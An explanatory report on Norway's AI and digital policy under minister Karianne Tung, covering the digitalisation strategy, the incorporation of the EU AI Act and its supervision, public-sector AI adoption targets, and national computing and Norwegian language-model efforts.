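# Karianne Tung on AI regulation and digital policy in Norway

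## Tung's career, her ministry and the digitalisation strategy

Karianne Oldernes Tung (born 1984) is a Norwegian Labour Party politician. She was Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance in Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre's government from 16 October 2023 to 11 September 2026, and the first person to lead the ministry of that name. Her responsibilities included regulating artificial intelligence, its use in public offices and, together with other ministers, the rules for online platforms. The EU adopted its AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, in 2024, less than a year after she took office. Norway is not an EU member but adopts most EU laws of this kind, and preparing for the AI Act became one of her main tasks.

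Tung comes from Stadsbygd in Trøndelag, in central Norway. She sat on the Rissa municipal council from 2003 to 2011 and on the Sør-Trøndelag county council for six years, working mostly on education. In 2013 she won a seat in the Storting, Norway's parliament. According to her official government biography, *Minister of Digitalisation and Public Governance Karianne Oldernes Tung*, she served on the health committee until June 2015 and then on the committee for transport and communications. She did not stand again in 2017. After a year as leader of Labour's newly merged Trøndelag chapter, she became a senior adviser at NTNU, the university of science and technology in Trondheim, and later chief executive of Trondheim Tech Port, a technology interest organisation. She joined the cabinet from that job, six years after leaving national politics.

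### The new ministry

Nikolai Astrup, a Conservative, became Norway's first digitalisation minister in January 2019. His party colleague Linda Hofstad Helleland followed a year later, with regional development added to the title. Støre dropped the post when he took power in 2021. He brought it back in October 2023 and, for the first time, gave it its own ministry.

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance opened on 1 January 2024. It took three departments and about 130 employees from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, where Tung had worked as a second minister until then. In the Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023), Støre said that growing use of technology offered great opportunities but also required "knowledge, management and regulation".

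AI was one item in a mixed portfolio. Tung answered for ICT policy and electronic communications, but also for the organisation of the civil service, the state's policy as an employer, government buildings (including the new government quarter in Oslo), the administration of the county governors and Norway's work on the UN's sustainable development goals. Three agencies that matter for AI came under her ministry, as the Norwegian Government's *Departments* sets out:

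- Datatilsynet, the data protection authority
- Digdir, the digitalisation agency, which advises public bodies on AI
- Nkom, the communications authority

Otherwise, her power was largely that of a coordinator. *Mer samordnet med nytt departement?* (Hamnen, 2024), a set of slides for a seminar in April 2024, reproduces the ministry's founding aims, which include being a driving force and coordinator ("pådriver og samordner") for the use of new digital technology in the state and in society. But the local government ministry kept municipal finances, the education ministry was responsible for research funding and supercomputers, and other ministers were responsible for health data and copyright. As digitalisation minister, she could press these colleagues and write requirements into the circular that binds government agencies, but she did not control their budgets.

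In her first months, Tung thought this division of labour could work. Six Conservative members of the Storting, including Astrup and Helleland, had put forward 20 proposals on AI, among them an independent AI council and a single "digital clean-up" of all laws that new technology had made unclear. Tung replied on 12 January 2024 in a letter attached to the Storting's *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2024). She did not think one clean-up could solve the problem. A government working group had found that Norwegian law was largely technology-neutral, meaning that it applies whether or not someone uses AI, and had advised each sector to deal with gaps as they appeared. On the council, she pointed to existing advisory bodies, such as Datatilsynet, the Consumer Council and the Board of Technology, and was "unsure" that more would help.

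The weakness of that answer is that having many competent bodies does not put anyone in charge. In *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024), Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) found that coordination was weak and that the responsible ministry had not taken the driving role. The ministry was eight months old by then, so at least some of the criticism must apply to those previously responsible for the field.

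### How an EU regulation becomes Norwegian law

Much of the law in Tung's field starts in Brussels. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market through the EEA Agreement, a treaty that obliges them to adopt the EU laws that govern it. The route has several steps:

1. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt the regulation. Norway has no vote in either. It can send experts to preparatory groups and try to persuade others early on.
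2. The three countries consider whether the regulation concerns the single market, in which case it is "EEA-relevant". The EEA Joint Committee, where they meet the EU, then adds it to the agreement. The committee decides by consensus and can make adaptations, for instance about which authority supervises companies in the three countries. Where Norway must change its laws to comply, the Storting has to consent.
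3. Norway enacts the rules. A regulation applies directly inside the EU, but in Norway it needs a Norwegian legal act to give it force. For a new statute, a ministry publishes a draft for public consultation (høring), collects written comments and sends a bill to the Storting.

Norway therefore gets its formal say after the EU has settled the text. Its remaining choices are mostly how to organise supervision, how to fit the rules to other Norwegian law, and how fast to move.

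Delays in incorporating EU laws were already a problem. *We shall strengthen the prerequisites for digitalisation*, a chapter of the Norwegian Government's strategy discussed below, cites a committee that reviewed the EEA Agreement and found that the backlog of laws awaiting incorporation had grown over the past decade. A table in the chapter lists some two dozen EU acts and proposals on digital matters, at different stages on the way to Norway. The Government promised to reduce the backlog, partly so that Norwegian companies would compete on the same terms as others in Europe. It also gave a political reason for accepting the arrangement, which was that the EU can challenge the large technology companies in a way that a single country like Norway cannot.

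The AI Act was also waiting for a Norwegian AI law (KI-loven) that would make it binding in Norway. Tung announced this law for late summer 2026 in the Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, but the Storting had not passed it when she left office.

### "The most digitalised country in the world"

The main policy document of Tung's tenure is the digitalisation strategy, *Fremtidens digitale Norge* ("The Digital Norway of the Future"), which the Government presented in autumn 2024 and which runs to 2030. The strategy covers the whole Government, but Tung's ministry coordinated digitalisation policy and she signed the foreword with Prime Minister Støre. While the strategy was being prepared, Støre told a new digitalisation forum that Norway should be the country most eager to digitalise and also "the most critical user", according to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsforum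 skal sette fart på digital og grønn omstilling*. Støre and Tung took a similar line in the *Foreword*, calling digitalisation a tool for coping with an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and not a goal in itself. They also warned of disinformation, deepfakes and the effects of screens on children, and wrote that "we should control technology".

The overriding aim is that Norway will be the most digitalised country in the world by 2030. In the first chapter, *Norway – the most digitalised country in the world*, the Government broke this down into targets, most of them with a starting figure:

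| Area | When the strategy appeared | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD ranking for public sector digitalisation | 4th | 1st |
| People offered broadband of at least 1 Gbit/s | 95.1% | Everyone |
| Government agencies that have reviewed or renewed their information security management | 80.9% | All |
| Municipalities that have done the same | 66.7% | 90% |
| Citizens' confidence in the public sector's privacy work | Down 12% since 2010 | Up 20% |
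| Government agencies struggling to recruit ICT specialists | 82.5% | Down by 15% |
| Enterprises with unmet needs for ICT skills | 64% | Below 55% |
| Government agencies using AI | 43% | All |
| Private enterprises using public sector data | 42% | 60% |
| Enterprises' use of new technologies such as cloud services and AI | Below the Nordic average | Best in the Nordic region |
| Holders of a high-security electronic ID | 4.5 million | 5 million |
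| Population with basic digital skills | 86% | 95% |

Some of these goals are much harder than others. The broadband goal was nearly met from the start, while the AI goal meant more than doubling the number of users in six years. The recruitment goal is modest. If the 15 per cent is a relative cut, about 70 per cent of agencies would still struggle to find specialists in 2030. The headline aim of becoming the most digitalised country has no measure of its own. The OECD ranking comes closest, but it covers only the public sector, so first place there would not show that Norway had met the aim.

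### What the strategy promised on AI

Section 4.2 of the Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas* covers AI. It centres on a "national infrastructure" for AI, by which the Government meant access to computing power and to language models that fit Norwegian and Sámi languages and Norwegian society. The Government argued that a language model reflects its training text, and that Norway has two written standards of Norwegian, many dialects, several Sámi languages, and its own laws and court rulings. Models that handle all this well need large amounts of good Norwegian text, and training them takes supercomputers with graphics processors, for which demand was far outpacing supply.

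The Government proposed 16 measures based on this. It would study how much computing power the country needed, how to use text from government agencies for training, and whether developers could get access to Lovdata, the country's main legal database. It would clarify what copyright law allows. It also promised to implement the AI Act, set up a national supervisory structure and change sector laws where necessary. There was also an extra NOK 200 million a year for AI research over five years, on top of roughly NOK 850 million that the Research Council already allocated to AI and robotics.

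The Government also acknowledged the risks of AI, including discrimination caused by biased data, threats to privacy and human autonomy, disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Its main responses were the AI Act, better guidance, and a requirement that all government agencies follow principles for responsible AI.

The listed commitments are weaker than the stated ambition. In several, the Government promises only to "investigate" or "facilitate". Only the target for AI adoption has numbers and dates, under which 80 per cent of government agencies should have adopted AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. On the AI Act, the Government said only that it would work to incorporate it into the EEA Agreement "as quickly as possible".

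### The AI strategy of 2020

The digitalisation strategy did not replace Norway's national AI strategy, which dates from January 2020 and the Conservative-led government of Erna Solberg. That earlier document aimed at "world-class AI infrastructure" in the form of suitable regulation, language resources, fast networks and computing power, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *National Strategy for AI* (2025). It also laid down seven ethical principles. AI should:

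- respect human autonomy and control
- be safe and technically robust
- protect privacy
- be transparent
- support inclusion and equal treatment
- benefit society and the environment
- be subject to accountability

These principles date from 2020 and the newer measures from 2024, when the Government wrote that the principles "still apply". Digdir built its guidance on the principles. A member of the Storting later proposed strategic steps to make Norway a leading user and developer of AI. In the Storting's *Svar på representantforslag fra stortingsrepresentant Christian Tybring-Gjedde*, the ministry responded by pointing to the digitalisation strategy's measures for AI and for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run and control its essential digital services without depending on foreign suppliers.

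By then much of the 2020 strategy had been carried out. The Storting's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024) lists 31 of its 51 measures as followed up, 18 as under way, one as stopped and one as not begun. The stopped measure was a platform for analysing health data, which ran into difficulty over an EU court ruling on transfers of personal data. The "followed up" category is generous and includes measures that had already ended, such as a programme linking start-ups with the public sector, which ran from 2021 to 2023, and an agreement with the University of Oslo on clear legal language. Still, most of the measures had led to something, so the strategy offered little direction for further work.

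The AI strategy's age had drawn criticism before Tung took office. A Conservative Party report, *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens*, noted that after three and a half years it was still the only AI strategy a Norwegian government had presented. It was still the only one when she left. Three days after the change of minister, the commentator Arild Haraldsen argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (2026) that her successor's first task had to be a completely new strategy. He noted that Tung had said AI policy must now move from experiments to systematic use.

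In early October 2026, the Government announced a rewrite of Norway's 2020 AI strategy, due for publication in the first half of 2027. Jørgenrud (2026) pointed out in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* that the old strategy came out almost three years before ChatGPT. The ministry then asked the public to say by 20 November how ambitious Norway should be, what the challenges and needs are, and which priorities and measures should come first. According to Rognsvåg (2026) in *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*, the new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said that widespread use of AI raised new questions about "security, power and control" and that the strategy would cover all sectors.

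### The handover

Micaelsen took over on 11 September 2026, when Støre reshuffled his cabinet. He had been Tung's state secretary, a deputy minister's post, in 2024–2025, and then spent a year in the same role at the finance ministry. Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet* reported that in his first remarks to the press he stressed that AI also has many negative sides and needs clear limits. Tung said she could rest a little now that he was succeeding her. She said she was proud to have had the chance, in her three years, to build "the digital foundation wall" ("den digitale grunnmuren") on which Norway would now build further.

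## Bringing the EU AI Act into Norwegian law

The Norwegian AI law was the largest unfinished task Tung left to her successor. She had started work on it before the EU formally adopted the AI Act, but when she left, the Government had not yet sent a bill to the Storting. It hoped to do so in spring 2027.

### The four levels of risk

Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), a story from the news agency NTB, includes Nkom's outline of the AI Act's four levels of risk:

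| Level | What the Act requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring, manipulation of vulnerable groups, live facial recognition in public places |
| High risk | Testing, documentation, supervision and follow-up | AI in health, education, recruitment, the courts and critical infrastructure |
| Limited risk | Clear labelling and information to users | Chatbots, recommendation systems |
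| Minimal risk | Nothing specific | Games, image filters, spell checkers |

The high-risk level creates most of the work for companies and public offices. It has two parts. Annex I of the Act covers AI used as a safety component in products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including education, hiring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the company behind it assesses this itself. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules on transparency and copyright.

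The EU planned to phase in the AI Act. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed that August. Most of the rest, including the Annex III duties, was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

### From "fast track" to "same starting line"

In late January 2024, about seven weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the main points of the Act, Tung went to Brussels. She said her ministry would not wait for the final text. It was already looking into a supervisory structure and preparing a "fast track" ("hurtigspor"), according to Digi.no's *IT-ministeren til Brüssel for å diskutere KI-regulering* (2024).

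DFØ, the government's agency for public management, delivered the study of supervision quickly, in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force in the EU. Tung then said that the goal was a decision "as fast as possible" that autumn, according to Digi.no's *Nkom foreslått som regulatør av kunstig intelligens* (2024). No decision came that autumn. She had also said she intended to present a legislative proposal in the first half of 2025, according to Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). A draft went out for consultation on the last day of that period, so she met the target only if she meant a draft rather than a bill.

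The decision on supervision came on 26 March 2025. In the Norwegian Government's press release, Tung said that "we are on the same starting line as the rest of the EU" and announced that the law would apply from late summer 2026. Her comparison was reasonable at the time for the main body of rules, which was due to apply in the EU in August 2026, but wrong for the bans, which had already applied there for seven weeks and had no equivalent in force in Norway.

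On 27 June 2025 the ministry told Datatilsynet in a letter, DFD's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025), that it aimed to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2026. Three days later it sent the draft law out for public consultation, with replies due by 30 September. The timetable was tight, because the Storting would have had to pass the bill within months, and Norway and the EU would have had to agree in the meantime on how to fit the Act into the EEA Agreement.

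### Why the Government chose Nkom

The AI Act requires each country to name at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on the market and can act against those that break the rules. One such authority must also coordinate the others and serve as the country's contact point with the EU. *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by the agency DFØ, compares four candidates for this coordinating role on criteria including independence, expertise and cost.

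| Candidate | Staff | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new body | None yet | A clear role, with no older tasks competing for attention | Slow and costly to set up while nobody knew how much work there would be |
| Datatilsynet | About 60 | Legal expertise and long experience of supervision | Little experience with product safety, too few staff, doubts about its neutrality |
| Digdir | About 380 | Knowledge of AI and experience in giving guidance | Little experience of supervision, and it supplies national digital services itself |
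| Nkom | About 170 | Experience in checking digital products against European rules | Little contact with municipalities and other users of AI, and several new tasks at once |

DFØ found none of the four ideal. It preferred Nkom because Nkom already checked radio and telecoms equipment under the same type of EU product law as the AI Act, and could in principle start as soon as it had the role. The other two agencies would first have to build that expertise.

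This conclusion assumes that supervision is the core of the job. But DFØ itself expected information and guidance to take the most time in the first few years, and Digdir and Datatilsynet do those better. It therefore recommended that all three agencies share the guidance work and run a joint "sandbox", where companies can test AI systems with help from the authorities. The Government adopted that cooperation too, but placed the sandbox in KI Norge, under Digdir.

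The case against giving Digdir the coordinating role is that its national services will probably come to contain AI, so it could end up coordinating its own supervision. Denmark gave the role to its Agency for Digital Government, although that agency also supplies national services.

The objection that Datatilsynet would not be neutral is more debatable. People in industry, and some in the health sector and elsewhere in the public sector, told DFØ they doubted whether an agency known for defending privacy would give enough weight to innovation. DFØ concluded that Datatilsynet would struggle to be credible as an impartial supervisor. But the AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, and it names data protection authorities as possible supervisors in some of the most sensitive fields. Datatilsynet's lack of staff and product safety experience seems a better reason to choose another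 agency.

DFØ also advised the Government to review the arrangement after three to five years, since so much about the work was uncertain.

### What the Norwegian draft adds

The draft makes the AI Act itself apply as Norwegian law. Norway cannot move a system from one risk level to another or soften the duties, so the ministry's own choices concern mainly who supervises and what happens to those who break the rules. Nkom (2025), in its reply to the consultation, described the proposed division of labour:

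- Sector authorities would supervise AI in the Annex I products they already check.
- Datatilsynet would supervise certain systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems in those fields.
- Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor, would handle high-risk AI in financial institutions.
- Nkom would take the rest of Annex III, which includes education, working life, critical infrastructure and essential services, on top of its coordinating role.

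Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would assess the organisations that check whether AI systems meet the requirements.

Under the draft, Nkom would supervise AI in schools, workplaces and welfare services, although it acknowledged that it had traditionally had no supervisory role in these sectors. DFØ had warned that Nkom knew little about municipalities and other users of AI, but DFØ had not examined who should supervise the uses listed in Annex III.

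The draft lets the authorities impose one-off fines for breaches, and running fines that grow until the offender complies, on public bodies as well as companies. The ministry proposed no criminal penalties. Nkom wanted it to look at that question again, since the threat of prison can make managers personally answerable but can also scare companies away from useful projects. Nkom also warned that unless the law covers Norway's continental shelf, companies working offshore could use high-risk AI without the safeguards that apply on land.

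### One supervisor or many?

The technology trade association TEK Norge made the clearest case for concentrating supervision, arguing in its *Høringssvar* that Nkom should supervise everything in Annex III. Norwegian companies often build one platform for several purposes, and a single product might sort job applicants, assess credit and identify people by their faces. Under the draft, such a company could have to deal with several supervisors. TEK Norge expected these supervisors to interpret the same rules differently and duplicate each other's expertise, and companies to be tempted to seek out the most lenient one. It also wanted companies to receive written guidance within ten working days of a first breach and to have 30 days to correct breaches they report themselves.

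Nkom shared part of this worry. It questioned whether many agencies could realistically develop specialised legal and technical expertise in AI when they would be competing for the same few experts. It thought its coordinating role would be difficult if the sector authorities lacked the capacity to supervise. Nkom was open to taking on more itself, but it supported separate roles for Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet.

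TEK Norge's argument is strongest for ordinary commercial products and weaker for police and border systems, where a supervisor's independence matters most. Nkom takes instructions from its ministry in most matters, while Datatilsynet is independent by law in data protection cases.

Datatilsynet was concerned that these systems might not be covered by the law at all, because the EEA Agreement covers the single market and parts of the AI Act on policing and borders may fall outside it. It therefore recommended that Norway adopt the whole Act, including the parts the agreement does not cover, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). It also proposed a national ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces).

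Other replies concerned the supervisors' knowledge of rights. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (LDO, 2025) gave the example of a medical system whose supplier specifies high accuracy for people with light skin and low accuracy for people with dark skin. The system could perform as documented, and so comply with the AI law, while giving some patients worse care. The ombud also thought the Act relies too heavily on companies' own judgement of whether an Annex III system is high-risk. The Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) wanted Norway to formally designate the ombud, Datatilsynet and the consumer authority as protectors of fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act, so that supervisors would draw on their expertise.

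On fines for public bodies, Nkom agreed with the ministry that a public authority's mistakes can seriously harm people's rights. TEK Norge accepted the principle but feared that fines would lead cautious managers to avoid AI, since a municipality earns nothing from a successful AI project and could, by TEK Norge's reading, be fined up to 35 million euros for a failed one. That would work against the Government's goal of having every agency use AI. TEK Norge proposed considering a public body's size and purpose when setting the fine, which seems sensible and would keep the deterrent.

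### The EU changes its timetable

On 19 November 2025, seven weeks after the Norwegian consultation closed, the European Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and postpone its high-risk rules. It entered into force in the EU on 27 July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS sets out the new dates in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*:

- The Annex III duties apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
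- The Annex I duties apply from 2 August 2028.
- New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, apply from 2 December 2026.

Six days after the omnibus took effect, Tung told NTB in an email that the Government would consult on the changes in autumn 2026 and had an "ambition" to present a bill in spring 2027. She wrote that progress would depend partly on negotiations with the EU about adaptations to the EEA Agreement.

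Her successor, Micaelsen, kept to the first part of this plan. According to *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026), Micaelsen opened the consultation on 30 October 2026 and said the changes would give businesses simpler requirements and more opportunities to test products. The consultation did not change any rules in Norway.

### One chatbot, two sets of rules

The omnibus left most of the Act's transparency duties in place, and these began to apply in the EU on 2 August 2026. Suppose a Norwegian company has built a customer service chatbot that generates its own answers. Its duties depend on where it offers the service:

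| Duty | Only in Norway | Also in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | No | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | No | Yes, from 2 December 2026 if the chatbot was on the market before 2 August, otherwise from launch |
| Label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest | No | Yes, from 2 August 2026, if the company publishes such content |
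| Explain how it uses personal data | Yes | Yes |

The first three duties come from the AI Act and the last from data protection law. A company that serves both markets could legally label the chatbot for its Swedish customers but not its Norwegian ones. It would probably find it simpler to label the chatbot for everyone, in which case Norwegians would benefit from a law that does not yet apply to them. Customers of a company that operates only in Norway would not get that benefit.

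### Does existing law fill the gap?

Tung told NTB that the delay did not make AI a free-for-all ("fritt fram"), because data protection law, the Penal Code and the Copyright Act still applied to its development and use. She had also relied on such technology-neutral laws in her letter to the Storting in January 2024.

She was right that these laws cover a lot. Data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, whether to train a model or to assess a job applicant, and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. The Penal Code applies to people who use AI for fraud or threats, and copyright law protects authors against unlawful copying. Discrimination law also applies, although she did not mention it.

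But these laws mostly deal with particular acts or kinds of data. They do not generally require a company to test and document a risky AI system before selling it, or to tell people that they are talking to a machine. They also do not replace the outright bans. *Nye KI-regler* (Funderud, 2026) describes a coming Norwegian ban, with exceptions, on employers using AI to interpret employees' emotions. Until the ban takes effect, an employee must rely on more general rules on privacy and working life, and the outcome will depend on the case.

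In December 2026, Norway lacks the EU's bans on certain AI practices, its transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose models, as well as an authority that can enforce them. Norway is less far behind than the missing law suggests, because the high-risk duties do not apply in the EU yet either. If the Storting passes the law in time, Norway could still have the high-risk duties for Annex III systems in place by December 2027, when they start to apply in the EU.

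### Where the delay came from

Norway caused some of the delay itself. The Government took seven months to act on DFØ's recommendation, although Tung had aimed for a decision that autumn. The draft law came out almost a year after the EU published the final Act. Both delays came before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

From November 2025, the EU bears more of the responsibility for Norway's delay. A bill in spring 2026 would have asked the Storting to approve deadlines that the EU was about to change. According to Teige, the ministry's consultation paper attributes the EU's postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and national supervision. Those delays mainly concerned the high-risk rules and do not explain why Norway still lacked the bans that had applied in the EU since February 2025.

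It is hard to say which side held up the EEA negotiations. The Act also needs the Storting's consent under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement, according to Europalov, a website that tracks EU legislation in Norway. Tung could not have completed either step alone, but both were routine for a law of this kind, so she could have allowed for them when she gave late summer 2026 as the date.

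## AI in the public sector, computing power and Norwegian language models

While her ministry was preparing the AI law, Tung was urging public bodies to start using AI. In April 2024 she announced that 80 per cent of the public sector should be using it by 2025. John Krogstie, a computer scientist at NTNU, has written that she became known for this expectation.

### The 80 per cent target

The target's scope was never quite clear. In a 2024 statement reproduced in Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Norway* (2025), Tung spoke of "the entire public sector", which would include municipalities and counties. Støre also spoke of the public sector as a whole in his *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar* (2024), and gave the end of 2025 as the deadline. But the digitalisation strategy that autumn applied both the 80 per cent target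 and its 2030 goal of full adoption only to government agencies. The difference matters because municipalities started far behind. Only 15 per cent of them had any experience with AI between 2021 and 2024, according to Ramboll's yearly survey, *IT i praksis 2026* (2026).

What counted as use also varied. The Government took its figures from a survey of central government employers. Just under 200 HR managers receive it twice a year, as Regjeringen.no's *Statens arbeidsgiverbarometer 2024* (2024) explains. Ramboll put its questions to heads of digitalisation and municipal chief executives, and counted an organisation as a user if it had adopted AI at least "to some extent" in its internal work and services. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år* gives the employer survey's results, which look much better than Ramboll's:

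| Share using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government bodies (employer survey) | 34% | No figure | 70% | No figure |
| Whole public sector (Ramboll) | 25% | 20% | 54% | 66% |

Norway missed its 80 per cent target for the public sector as a whole. Ramboll collected its 2026 answers between February and April, just after the deadline. In November 2026, *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* (Wien, 2026) reported that three in four municipalities had adopted AI, still below 80 per cent almost a year after the deadline. Central government may have met the target, since it had reached 70 per cent with part of 2025 left.

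Most of this use is limited. In Ramboll's 2026 survey, 62 per cent of respondents said they had adopted AI "to some extent", and only about 4 per cent had adopted it to a large or very large extent. The most common use was analysing documents and writing drafts, which 59 per cent had in daily operation, while 43 per cent used chatbots or similar assistants. Only 17 per cent had AI built into their specialist systems, for instance to support decisions, and 5 per cent used it for predictions such as when a building will need maintenance.

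### Problems before solutions

Lisa Reutter, a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI in the Norwegian public sector since 2018, told the broadcaster NRK in April 2024 that the target was so unrealistic she almost had to laugh. According to Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsministeren får kritikk for offentlig KI-mål* (2024), her main objection was that one has to find problems before coming up with solutions. She also found funding, skills and political goals lacking.

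Tung saw AI as a core tool for renewing the public sector. Teknisk Ukeblad reported her argument that it could free up time, improve services and let the state use its people where it needed them most. Her argument reflected the digitalisation strategy's concern about a shortage of workers. In Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*, she said she was glad that so many state bodies already used AI because it gave people and businesses better, simpler and faster services.

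Reutter was right about the number for the public sector as a whole, though the sector came closer than her laughter suggested. Her main objection is harder to test, because a count of users doesn't measure time saved or better services. Ramboll found that more organisations than before reported benefits, especially faster work, but that these mostly stayed with individual employees. Few organisations had turned them into lasting changes in how they worked. There are self-reported exceptions, such as Alver municipality, whose chief executive, Christian Fotland, told Wien that AI was already having a large effect there.

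It is also doubtful how much of the growth the target caused. In the 2026 survey, 70 per cent of public bodies were testing, using or developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of small and medium-sized private companies, which had no 80 per cent target. Ready-made chatbots and writing tools became widely available in these years, and many public bodies would probably have adopted them without the target. It may still have persuaded cautious managers to start.

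By the end of Tung's tenure, some in the field wanted AI policy to focus less on how many people use AI and more on getting useful systems into operation, as Stokke (2026) argued in *KI-politikken må handle mer om gjennomføring*. After the Government presented its budget in October 2026, TEK Norge complained that the 120 million kroner for AI did not match the ambitions, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*. TEK Norge's members sell technology and would benefit from more funding, but Reutter, who had no such commercial interest, had also asked about funding.

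### KI Norge and the sandbox

Tung's main response to the shortage of skills was KI Norge, a national advice centre inside Digdir that serves public bodies and companies. She launched it in June 2026 with its director, Hans Christian Holte, who previously led Nav, the state welfare agency. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, she said it was for organisations that want to use AI but do not know whether they are allowed to, do not know where to begin, or cannot afford consultants.

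Public bodies did need help with AI. Nine in ten told Ramboll that uncertainty about risk was at least to some extent a barrier to using AI safely, and as many said the same about lack of skills. Only one in seven felt that national authorities gave them good support on AI to a large extent. Public bodies wanted practical advice, above all on legal questions. Ramboll wrote the report with KI Norge and its parent agency, which had an interest in showing that the centre was needed. But Ramboll asked the questions before the centre opened, and the answers are fairly lopsided.

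The timing was odd, however, because public bodies were supposed to adopt AI before KI Norge, their national advice centre, opened. Tung had described the plan for the centre to the Storting in May 2025, and it opened about half a year after the deadline for the 80 per cent target.

KI Norge also shares responsibility for the regulatory sandbox with Nkom and Datatilsynet. Organisations can develop, train and test AI systems there under controlled conditions before putting them on the market or into use. For example, a start-up with a program for sorting hospital referrals could find out early whether the AI Act treats the program as high-risk and what documentation it would need. The authorities learn where the rules are hard to apply and can share this with others. Tung expected start-ups and smaller companies to benefit most, since they rarely have in-house lawyers.

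The AI Act requires countries to set up such sandboxes. Christian Tybring-Gjedde, the member of the Storting whose proposal Tung was answering, had wanted to go further and create a national framework for temporary exemptions from existing rules while companies test AI. Tung offered the sandbox but promised no exemptions. This was the more cautious choice, because even a temporary test can harm real patients or job applicants. But until Norway passes the AI law, the sandbox can only prepare companies for AI Act duties that do not yet bind them in Norway.

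### Olivia and KI-fabrikken

In the same letter, Tung described a national infrastructure for AI with three parts: computing power, a unit at the National Library that makes Norwegian language models, and authorities to enforce the AI Act and give advice.

The most powerful part of the computing infrastructure is Olivia, a supercomputer 60 metres underground in a former mine on the west coast, cooled with water from the fjord. Sigma2, the state's supplier of supercomputers, runs it. Olivia opened in 2025 with 304 graphics processors (GPUs), and Sigma2 added 144 in February 2026, for a total of 448. In Sigma2's *Olivia expands* (2026), chief executive Hildegunn Vada said that demand for computing power had "skyrocketed" and that Norwegian researchers now had the tools to develop new language models.

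Sigma2's main users had long been university researchers. In November 2025, KI-fabrikken opened these resources to companies and public bodies, which can use the machines and get help from Sigma2's experts without building up either themselves. Tung visited Olivia for the opening and said that Norway had to use what academia had built over many years of investment. The Research Council and the EU pay for the service, which belongs to a European network around LUMI, a larger supercomputer in Finland, according to Sigma2's *KI-fabrikken* (2025).

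Olivia's 448 GPUs are a lot for a Norwegian hospital or software company, but very few compared with what the largest AI companies have. Norway can therefore use Olivia to train and adapt small models, but not to compete in building the largest ones. Støre made a similar point about money in his 2024 speech, calling the extra billion kroner for AI research a big decision for a government but very small compared with private investment.

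### Data centres

According to the website of the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, the Government presented a strategy in summer 2025 to make the commercial data centre industry sustainable, secure and useful to the economy, and Tung called data centres key to making Norway the most digitalised country in the world. The Government also introduced security requirements for data centres.

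Electricity is the obvious difficulty. In 2024 Støre, citing figures from Tung, said that an AI search used about 30 times as much power as an ordinary one and that supplying enough energy for large data centres would be a huge challenge. Such ratios differ between models and go out of date quickly, but total demand can keep growing even if each search uses less power. In November 2026, with Micaelsen as minister, the Government announced that it wanted "controlled growth" of data centres.

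### Borealis and the newspapers

The language models raised a different problem because much of the best Norwegian text for training them is under copyright and belongs to newspapers and book publishers. The Government therefore commissioned the Mímir project, in which the National Library, the University of Oslo and NTNU trained 17 models of the same size (7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) on different selections of text, including copyrighted newspapers and books. According to Sigma2's *Mímir* (2025), high-quality text of this kind made the models significantly better, particularly at factual accuracy and rich language.

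This gave publishers an argument for payment and the National Library a reason to agree. In August 2026 the library launched new models in a series called Borealis, which it had trained partly on newspaper text under an agreement that compensates the publishers. It used this text both in pre-training, where a model learns the language from a large amount of text, and in fine-tuning, where developers adapt the model to particular tasks. The series covers both written standards of Norwegian and includes models for Sámi and for turning speech into text. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) describes how Vada opened her speech at the launch with the example of a ninth-grader who would soon be using a school laptop to ask a chatbot for homework help in Norwegian.

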